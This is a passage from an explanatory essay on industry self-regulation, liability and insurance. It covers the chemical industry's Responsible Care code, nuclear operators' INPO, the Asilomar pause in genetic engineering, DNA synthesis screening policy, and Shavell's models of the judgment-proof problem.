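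The result implies that without the code, members would have had about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members. That is hard to believe, even though members ran larger and more polluting plants. The estimate is also statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the code had no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That smaller reduction is more plausible and would still save about $180 million a year.

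The findings on pollution and accidents can both be true, because a company gains much more from preventing an accident than from cutting pollution. An explosion wrecks its equipment, injures its workers and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Preventing one often depends mainly on senior managers paying attention. Responsible Care makes chief executives sign an annual report and answer to their peers at regional meetings, and once managers take an interest, workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases usually means buying new equipment. The law did not restrict some of these releases, so a company that cut them might get nothing back. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already profitable, and to have failed when they had to spend money for other people's benefit.

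Even the safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the code worked mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Adding outside auditors

King recalls in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry first resisted his and Lenox's findings and then acted on them. In 2002 Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, told the *Duke Chronicle* that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The same year the association voted to require every member to hire independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. All members had to obtain their first certificate by the end of 2007 and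 must renew it every three years.

King and Lenox had argued that a code needs penalties and "informed outsiders" to find members that shirk, so the reform tested part of their argument. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared releases from 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Because serious accidents are rare, they could have missed a small improvement, though probably not a large one.

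One likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system. They check that the company has procedures and follows them, so it can pass without reducing its chemical releases. An auditor can hold a company only to what the code requires, and Responsible Care has always let members set their own targets.

### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to raise its own standards, and the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined.

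They had good reason to. American regulators approved no new nuclear plant for more than thirty years after the accident, although orders had been declining before it. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", which gave the political scientist Joseph Rees the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. The book is the first detailed account of INPO, which Rees judges a surprising success.

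INPO begins by inspecting each plant about every two years. A team of around twenty INPO employees and experienced operators on loan from other companies spends two weeks there. They watch the staff at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the law.

The team then reports to the plant's managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO keeps the ratings and reports from the public. Secrecy makes the staff franker, since nothing they admit will appear in a newspaper, but it also prevents neighbours and journalists from using the ratings to put pressure on a bad plant.

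The pressure comes from other chief executives. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president shows them how each company's plants have performed. Executives with the best results receive applause, and those with the worst have to face colleagues whose own businesses depend on those plants improving. A chief executive with no technical training may not be able to judge a valve or a maintenance record, but can easily understand a low ranking.

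If a company still does not improve, INPO visits more often, and its president writes to the chief executive and then to the board. A poor rating can also raise the company's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. As a last resort, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut.

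### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of these methods came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO criticised the company in a study in December 1985 and again in a letter, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 after a series of errors, which the agency attributed to inattention and complacency among the operators. The problem continued despite INPO's criticism and the fine.

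On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut. Investigators had found inattentive operators in the control room, some of whom had slept on duty. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, later called the inattentiveness "pervasive" and blamed the company's management for failing to correct it. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric an extra $5 million a month for replacement electricity. In October the NRC put off its review of the company's reform plan because the plan did not deal with weaknesses in senior management.

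INPO's president, Zack Pate, and his staff then met a special committee of the company's board in December. In a private letter in January 1988, INPO told the committee that serious problems persisted at the plant and in the company's head office. It later asked for the letter to be made public. Pate wrote that Peach Bottom "was an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president resigned on 3 February (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). That summer, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, a paper by the NRC's most senior official (Stello, 1988), put forward penalties for the company and for individual operators. The first reactor restarted in April 1989.

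INPO had identified the problems more than a year before the shutdown but could not make the company act. Its pressure worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and every month of delay was costing the company millions. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a threat that gives INPO's private warnings their force. The episode also shows that a small fine achieves little, even when it comes from a federal regulator. INPO's pressure probably helped, because it put the industry's authority behind the charge that the company's leaders were at fault. But the NRC was making the same charge, so nobody can say which of them forced the president out.

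### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors run far better now than they did in 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times, and by the 2000s most reactors had no automatic shutdowns in a normal year. Each one means that something has gone wrong and puts extra strain on the safety systems. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's leaders credited self-regulation with transforming the industry's safety and performance when they appeared before the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

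It is hard to establish how much INPO improved reactor safety. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it, but every reactor owner joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no outside group for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and ordered many changes to equipment and training, and operators gained experience every year.

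Financial incentives also helped improve reactors' performance. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought up reactors from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly because shutdowns became fewer and shorter. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner benefits from fewer breakdowns, just as a chemical company benefits from fewer accidents. The improvement in reactor performance is therefore weak evidence that INPO can get companies to take unprofitable precautions.

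The figures also measure everyday reliability, which is only indirectly related to the chance of a meltdown. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to do so alone. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor and the emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

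The acid had been corroding the lid for years, so INPO's teams must have visited the plant more than once while the hole was growing. The plant's own staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid but had not cleaned them all off. The NRC also missed the damage. It regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and in late 2001 it let the owner, FirstEnergy, postpone an inspection for cracks until February. The plant stayed shut for two years, and INPO afterwards wrote a set of principles on safety culture for all its members. INPO and the NRC were meant to catch each other's mistakes, but both had formed a good opinion of a plant that ran well. A regulator behind the code helps when the industry's inspectors have found a problem and cannot get it fixed, as at Peach Bottom, but it helps much less when both sets of inspectors miss the same problem.

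### Why INPO had more power over its members

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 of about 1,500 chemical firms in 1990 | Every owner of a commercial reactor, about 55 companies at the start |
| Competition among members | Strong | Weak at first, as most were local monopolies |
| Visibility of lapses | Companies assessed themselves; accidents were obvious, but releases were estimates | Visiting experts watched the staff at work |
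| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | A bad rating in front of other chief executives, letters to the board, a report to the regulator |
| Regulator behind the code | None enforced it | The NRC could inspect a plant and shut it |

Every condition favored INPO, so the two cases cannot show which one mattered most. The small number of companies made free-riding easier to spot and gave each company a larger stake in the industry's reputation. Because the companies did not compete for customers, they could share their methods without helping a rival. But Philadelphia Electric operated under all of these conditions in 1986 and still ignored INPO, which suggests that the power to shut a plant was essential, at least for the worst performers.

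That power can come from trading partners as well as from a public regulator. Nash describes a stricter code among the companies that store and deliver chemicals. Their trade association expelled three members in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. It could be strict because its members needed membership to do business. Responsible Care required the big manufacturers to check their distributors, and a distributor that failed could lose its supplies. In 2002 Nash was still calling for research on whether the distributors' code reduced pollution or accidents, so the case shows only that an industry body can punish its members when powerful trading partners back it.

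Self-regulation also has serious defenders. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study of Responsible Care in Australia, the law professor Neil Gunningham argues that the chemical industry had unusually good conditions for genuine self-regulation, though he acknowledges that critics often call such codes a sham. The industry was dominated by large international companies that depended on their public image and could not hide an explosion. They could not improve that image for long without improving their plants. Self-regulation can also adapt faster than legislation and set stricter requirements than the law.

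Gunningham and Rees developed the defence in 1997, arguing that an industry body can create an "industrial morality", a shared sense of what a decent company does, that guides managers even when nobody is checking. Models of free-riding leave this out because they assume that managers only weigh costs. A study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies by Howard and colleagues, summarised by Nash, offers some evidence for the idea. Some managers said that Responsible Care had changed little, but others called it a whole new way of thinking and invested heavily in it. All 16 had started to audit the firms that carried their chemicals. An average across hundreds of factories can hide real improvement at the best of them, but that improvement does not help people who live near the worst.

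Gunningham did not think the industry's goodwill would be enough. He expected the market's demand for quick profits to weaken the code, and small and medium-sized companies had much less to gain from it than large ones. He therefore recommended that government and outside groups oversee the industry's efforts. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill came to a similar view when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its final report, calls for more effective government oversight but treats the industry's commitment to change its own safety culture as the most crucial step. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, wanted such a body to have a regulator's firm backing and said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil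 Drilling Safety* (2010).

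## Restraint under threat of law: biology from Asilomar to DNA screening

INPO could call on a regulator that already had the power to shut down a reactor. Sometimes the threat that government will impose new rules is enough to make an industry restrain itself. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained why in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. They will do so only if the law would give them much more than they already have, so an industry can prevent the law by giving them part of what they want in advance.

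### Just enough to prevent a law

Suppose a law would be worth G to the public, and the industry's voluntary restraint is already worth R. A campaign for the law costs K and succeeds with probability p. Citizens gain from campaigning only if

p × (G − R) > K

The industry can therefore prevent a campaign with restraint worth G − K/p, and it has no reason to offer more.

Suppose a group of factories releases 100 tonnes of a toxic gas a year, and each tonne does the neighbours $1 million of harm. A law would stop all of it, and a campaign for the law would cost the neighbours $30 million and would certainly succeed. If the factories cut 70 tonnes on their own, the law would prevent only another $30 million of harm, so the neighbours would gain nothing by campaigning and the factories could go on releasing the other 30 tonnes. If the campaign had only an even chance of success, the factories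 would need to cut only 40 tonnes to head it off. If the chance were 30 percent, they would not need to cut any.

Voluntary restraint therefore falls short of what a law would require, and the gap grows as laws become harder to pass. Restraint should also weaken when the threat of a law fades. A factory will probably keep a filter it has already paid for, but it can stop routine inspections as soon as an election makes a new law unlikely.

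Maxwell and his co-authors still think that both sides can gain. The voluntary cut in the example leaves the neighbours $70 million better off, exactly as much as if they had won their law and paid for the campaign. It also saves the factories the cost of stopping the last 30 tonnes. But this works only for people who could have campaigned, so the industry need not offer anything to foreigners or future generations. The example also treats the factories as a single decision-maker, whereas a hundred separate owners would each prefer the others to make the cuts.

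The three economists tested their theory on toxic releases in American states around 1990. As the theory predicts, releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which should make a campaign easier to organise. But factory managers in those states may also have cared more about pollution themselves.

### The pause in genetic engineering

Molecular biologists restrained themselves in 1974, before any legislator had proposed a law. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters to DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Other scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread the monkey virus's genes to people. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy "recombinant" DNA, made by joining DNA from different sources,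 as they multiplied. Scientists who discussed this work at a conference that June wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg.

In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had been harmed. Sundaram (2023) reports in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that Berg later recalled there being no data either showing or ruling out a danger.

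The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed that most experiments could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments, including some with DNA from disease-causing organisms. But according to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, James Watson, Cohen and Boyer all voted against the recommendations.

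In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the work it paid for. A scientist who broke them could lose a grant. Private companies spending their own money did not have to follow them, and Boyer helped found one of the first, Genentech, that year. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have covered companies, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a binding rule in 1977 that applied to every laboratory in the city.

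Sundaram reports that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists kept to the 1974 pause even though no inspectors were checking. They lost little by waiting, because the pause was short and their rivals were waiting too. The leading researchers knew one another, and anyone who broke the pause would probably have struggled to publish the result. Hardly anyone had money at stake yet. Once the guidelines were in force, most academic scientists also depended on the agency that had issued them.

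The model of regulatory threat explains only part of this. Berg's committee asked for a complete halt to some experiments when no law was in prospect, so its members seem to have been worried about the danger itself. The threat mattered more at Asilomar, where Loke considers the wish to avoid outside regulation a large motive. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as Congress was losing interest. The model predicts that restraint will fade as the threat of law does, but scientists had also found growing evidence that most of the experiments were safe, which would have justified the change anyway.

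### What the scientists left off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological warfare and gene therapy (altering a patient's genes to treat disease) off the agenda, and only one specialist in ethics attended. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the scientists had treated recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". They asked how to do the experiments safely, but not what the experiments were for or how others might abuse them.

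Blue and Hogan (2024) take the criticism further in *Getting democracy wrong*. Under the Asilomar approach, the people who develop a technology decide which of its dangers deserve discussion, and the public can only react to their proposals. Some of these developers may also profit from the technology. Blue and Hogan draw on the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who argues that in a democracy the public should decide together what a technology is for.

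Berg credited Asilomar's success to its narrow agenda, because the scientists discussed plausible dangers that they knew how to reduce. He may well have been right. A few days of argument about germ warfare would probably not have produced rules for laboratories, and a treaty banning biological weapons was about to take effect. But the scientists also left out gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it with recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval. The NIH penalised him and he lost research grants, but only after he had treated the patients.

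In 2000 many of the original organisers met again at Asilomar, this time with philosophers, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, they agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become too polarised for consensus, and arguments over genetically modified food had shown that scientists' assurances about safety did not settle the public's concerns. Too many scientists now had commercial interests in the outcome.

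### Rival codes for mail-order DNA

By 2000, laboratories could send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post instead of making it themselves. A terrorist might use the same service to obtain part of a dangerous virus. Companies can reduce this risk by screening, which means checking each order against known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, American legislators tightened the rules on dangerous germs, and DNA companies had reason to expect that they would be regulated next.

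In 2009 two groups of companies proposed different codes. A trade association of newer and smaller firms, mostly European, wanted an expert to examine suspicious orders. Some established firms, mostly American, first proposed a cheaper code that relied more on automatic checks. Four companies had about 80 percent of the market, so their choice mattered greatly.

Free-riding does more damage in DNA screening than in the chemical industry. Neighbours get most of the benefit of pollution cuts even if one factory in ten doesn't make them, but a determined terrorist can go to the one DNA company in ten that doesn't screen its orders.

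The larger companies eventually adopted a stricter code than the one they had first proposed. The US Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in November 2009 and the final version in 2010. The guidance was voluntary, and Loke notes with surprise that it was weaker than either private code. In the model of regulatory threat, firms do less than a law would require. The DNA companies promised more than the government asked for, so something other than the threat of law must have motivated them.

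### Customers who insist on screening

Part of the pressure came from large drug companies, which buy a lot of synthetic DNA. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, Von Engelhardt and Maurer built an economic model of how such customers can regulate their suppliers. A drug company may have more to lose from a terrorist attack than the firm that sold the DNA. If the government banned synthetic DNA afterwards, or public anger made it unusable, the company could lose the profits from every medicine it hoped to develop with it.

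A large customer can refuse to buy from any supplier that does not screen all its orders, including those from other customers. Suppose that each year a supplier earns $900,000 from drug companies and $300,000 from small laboratories that don't care about screening, and spends $200,000 on screening. If it stopped screening, it would save that $200,000 but lose the drug companies' $900,000. The small laboratories cannot make a comparable threat, because no supplier could survive on their orders alone, so they end up buying screened DNA too.

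A large customer raises both q and V in the earlier condition c < q × V. It raises q because it can send its own auditors to the supplier, which makes it more likely than the public to discover a lapse, and it raises V because it can take away most of the supplier's business at once. Powerful trading partners strengthened the chemical distributors' code in the same way.

The drug companies still had to choose between two codes, and they knew less about screening than their suppliers did. Von Engelhardt and Maurer argue that the companies should prefer the stricter code if newcomers propose it. In the model, each supplier carries an expected cost from lawsuits after an attack, however little it sells, and only a large firm can spread that cost over many orders. Stricter screening makes an attack less likely, which reduces the cost and lets smaller firms survive. Established firms may therefore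 favour weak rules to keep competitors out. Newcomers would propose a strict code only if they could profit under it, so customers can infer that the code is affordable.

This matches what happened in 2009, but von Engelhardt and Maurer illustrate the argument with diagrams rather than proving it in general. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that idealistic executives drove the effort and found it easier to act on their beliefs in small companies.

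Even powerful customers demand too little screening in the model, for two reasons. If courts cannot make suppliers pay for the full damage of an attack, customers respond to a DNA price that is too low to reflect the danger. Customers also count only their own losses from a ban. Suppose an attack would lead to a ban that cost drug companies $10 billion in profits and patients $30 billion in health benefits. Screening that makes an attack one percentage point less likely is then worth $100 million to the companies but $400 million to the companies and patients together, excluding the harm to the attack's victims.

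Von Engelhardt and Maurer reject some scholars' hope that fear of a harsh government reaction, such as a ban, can make up for weak liability. Fear leads customers to demand more screening, but a ban would also destroy a useful technology, and customers would bear only part of that loss. The gap between the screening they demand and the screening society needs therefore grows. The gap is smaller where drug companies have more market power, because they then receive more of the benefit of new medicines and have more to protect.

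### Twenty leads and six cases

Loke looked for other examples of private groups coordinating to reduce a technology's danger to outsiders, hoping to learn whether AI developers might do the same. Loke found 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private groups led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. The harm criterion counted half as much as the others. Using these scores and some intuition, Loke shortlisted seven cases, then dropped one about early American aviation for lack of information.

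Of the remaining six, the two most successful were Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research out of German hands. Szilard persuaded colleagues, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, to hold back results, and the National Academy of Sciences later worked with journals to withhold sensitive papers. The other four were the DNA companies' codes, biology journals' efforts to restrict dangerous publications, synthetic biologists' attempt to govern their own field, and efforts in nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules.

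Loke found five factors that seemed to help:

- a danger that people could easily see, such as the war in Szilard's case
- a government that looked ready to step in
- a small field or industry
- support from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers
- support from eminent scientists

The most successful efforts had all or nearly all of these. The nanotechnology efforts failed, which Loke connects with the lack of any event that made the danger seem real. The synthetic biologists, who had no gatekeeper backing them, also failed. Szilard succeeded without any threat of regulation, so such a threat is not always necessary, though he was helped by making his case during a world war.

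Six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Most of them come from biology, and Loke calls the scores highly subjective. In all six, somebody tried to organise restraint, so the cases may help explain why some attempts succeeded but not why attempts occur in some fields and not in others. To explain that, Loke would also have needed to study dangerous technologies whose makers never attempted restraint.

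In the best-documented cases, private groups write the first rules and the government later adopts or adapts them. The US government gave nuclear secrecy the force of law in 1946. The NIH adapted the Asilomar recommendations in 1976, and the health department followed the DNA companies' rules with its own in 2010. The first private rules, and what they omit, can therefore have a lasting influence.

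### From voluntary guidance to conditions on funding

The 2010 guidance on DNA orders worked "reasonably well" in its first five years, according to a review by JCVI, an American genetics institute. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the industry updated its standards in 2017 and the government revised its guidance in 2023. The White House's OSTP then issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which scientists with federal grants for biological research would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders.

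In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether a new version existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026.

The new policy is much stricter than the 2010 guidance. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its requirements. Scientists with federal funding for biological research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every customer and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has tested. New machines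 that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse most jobs that an approved system has not cleared. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the change but pointed to several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out DNA-making machines already in use. NIST has much to do in a short time, and its funding for the work is not guaranteed. Even approved systems will probably miss some orders, since outside tests have repeatedly found weaknesses in screening.

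The largest gap is the one the NIH left in 1976. The policy binds people who take federal money and leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The White House left the same gap in its July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research and acknowledged there that only a new statute could cover everyone, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The gap matters more now than in 1976, when there was hardly any private biotechnology industry. Terrorists are also unlikely to apply for federal grants, so rules tied to funding would probably not bind them.

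Other governments have also been moving from advice towards requirements. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. By May 2026 Britain, the European Union and New Zealand were taking steps towards requiring screening, according to a campaigners' press release, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The act was still a proposal when a committee of the Austrian parliament debated it in October 2026 (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026).

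Many American DNA companies now want a binding law. In June 2026, leaders of several manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by DNA suppliers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has a similar bill, but neither had become law by mid-November.

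These companies are asking for a law, whereas in the model of regulatory threat, firms restrain themselves to avoid one. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, explains why in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the sale. A law would add little cost for companies that already screen and would make rivals that don't pay for screening too.

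## Liability and insurance, and the disasters too large to pay for

Liability covers the third-party harm that reputation mostly misses. Fishermen downstream of a polluting factory can't take their business elsewhere, but they can sue. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If courts always made careless firms pay for the full harm, every firm would have a reason to take the precautions worth their cost, and nobody would need to write safety rules in advance.

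### Lawsuits or safety rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which helps when the firm understands the danger better than officials do. Liability works badly when the firm couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Lawsuits are also expensive. Estimates cited in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) suggest that for every dollar a victim receives, the system spends a dollar or more on lawyers and other costs. But those costs arise only after someone is hurt, while a regulator pays its inspectors every year.

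| | Car maker | Pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The maker knows its designs; regulators have accident statistics | The scientists know their experiments; nobody has a good estimate of the chance of an escape |
| Could it pay? | Yes, for almost any crash | Not for a pandemic |
| Would anyone sue? | Usually, if a defect caused the crash | Perhaps not, because the source may stay unknown |
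| Administrative cost | Lawsuits are costly but follow only from injuries | Inspection costs money every year, but there are few laboratories to inspect |

Liability can control much of the risk from cars but very little of the risk from a laboratory that could start a pandemic. Five years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it had come from a laboratory. When harm is hard to trace, courts can partly make up for it by raising damages. If only one polluter in four is caught, quadruple damages restore the right incentive on average. But raising damages doesn't help when a laboratory couldn't pay even the ordinary damages for a pandemic.

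### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets could cause a disaster that costs $20 billion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution is worth $200 million a year to society (1 percent of $20 billion). But the company can lose only its $2 billion, so the precaution is worth only $20 million a year to the company, and it declines.

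More generally, suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by d. The accident would do harm h, the firm has assets y, and the chance that victims successfully sue is q. The firm takes the precaution only if

c < d × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

If the company in the example had only an even chance of being sued, the precaution would be worth just $10 million to it.

A judgment-proof firm may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Under that rule, the $50 million precaution would save the company its whole expected liability of $40 million (2 percent of $2 billion),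 but the company would still do better without it.

Evidence from oil drilling suggests the problem is real. The economist Judson Boomhower (2019), whom Trout cites, studied a Texas law that made oil and gas producers post a financial guarantee against the damage they might leave behind. About 5 percent of producers left the business immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Environmental damage, including contaminated groundwater, then fell sharply.

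Insurance could give the $2 billion company the right incentive, but the company has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover would be $400 million a year (2 percent of $20 billion), and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses that the company could otherwise leave to its victims. So the government may have to make insurance compulsory. If the insurer then charged only $200 million to companies that took the precaution, the company would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $200 million in premiums.

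The policy doesn't have to cover the whole disaster. This precaution becomes worthwhile once the company and its insurer together stand to lose more than $5 billion, so a little over $3 billion of cover on top of the company's own assets would be enough.

But the insurer has to know whether the company has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges $400 million either way, a fully insured company saves nothing by being careful, and insurance has removed even the $20 million incentive it had before. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Shavell notes that insurers can check a safety device more easily than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear operator trains its staff.

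### Why liability and regulation often work better together

A regulator that can't tell which firms are most dangerous has to set the same minimum standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Liability relies on firms' better knowledge of their own risks, but it deters them less when they may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed that regulation and liability can each partly correct the other's weakness.

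In his numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and every amount in that range is equally common. With regulation alone, the best rule requires every firm to spend $86.12 on precautions. If victims can also sue, the best required minimum depends on how much the firms fear lawsuits.

| Each firm's assets | Chance of being sued after an accident | Best minimum spending | Firms that spend only the minimum |
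|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

When firms have $80,000 in assets and are usually sued, fear of lawsuits makes most of them spend more on safety than the regulator requires. The regulator can therefore lower the minimum, which spares the safest firms some needless expense, and still keep firms from being too careless. When firms have $60,000 and only half of them are sued, the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make any firm do more than the rule requires.

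Using both liability and regulation is therefore best when liability works fairly well but not perfectly. If firms could always pay and were always sued, liability alone would be enough. In the model, regulation alone is best for the pathogen laboratory, because its assets and its chance of being sued are both tiny compared with the danger. Regulation also becomes more valuable when officials know about a danger that firms underestimate. However, the model leaves out administrative costs and assumes that the regulator always tries to serve the public.

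### When insurers act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect its clients, charge careful ones less, require clients to pay part of any loss, or refuse to cover them. American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But insurers have also covered careless clients without trying to make them more careful.

Trout's framework for predicting which will happen has two steps. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could profit if more developers had to buy cover. According to the article, the company did not fund the research.) The first step is to ask whether firms would take too little care without insurance. An insurer can add little if customers already punish careless firms. It can help more when rare disasters harm third parties, because firms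 may be judgment-proof, expect a government rescue, or be too optimistic.

The second step is to ask whether the insurer would find it worthwhile to make its clients safer. People in the industry told Trout that policies worth more than about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, do especially well. Competition can weaken insurers' efforts, because after one insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower price.

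Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), cited by Trout, found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 percent when an American state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. By contrast, the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout expects funds like this to create the worst moral hazard, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

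Insurers are poor at preventing harm that appears decades after the mistake that caused it. Asbestos poisoned workers in the 1950s and 1960s, but most of the lawsuits came much later, when raising premiums could no longer change anyone's conduct. A liability insurer can also save money by helping its clients win in court, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about than negligence.

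### Insuring nuclear power

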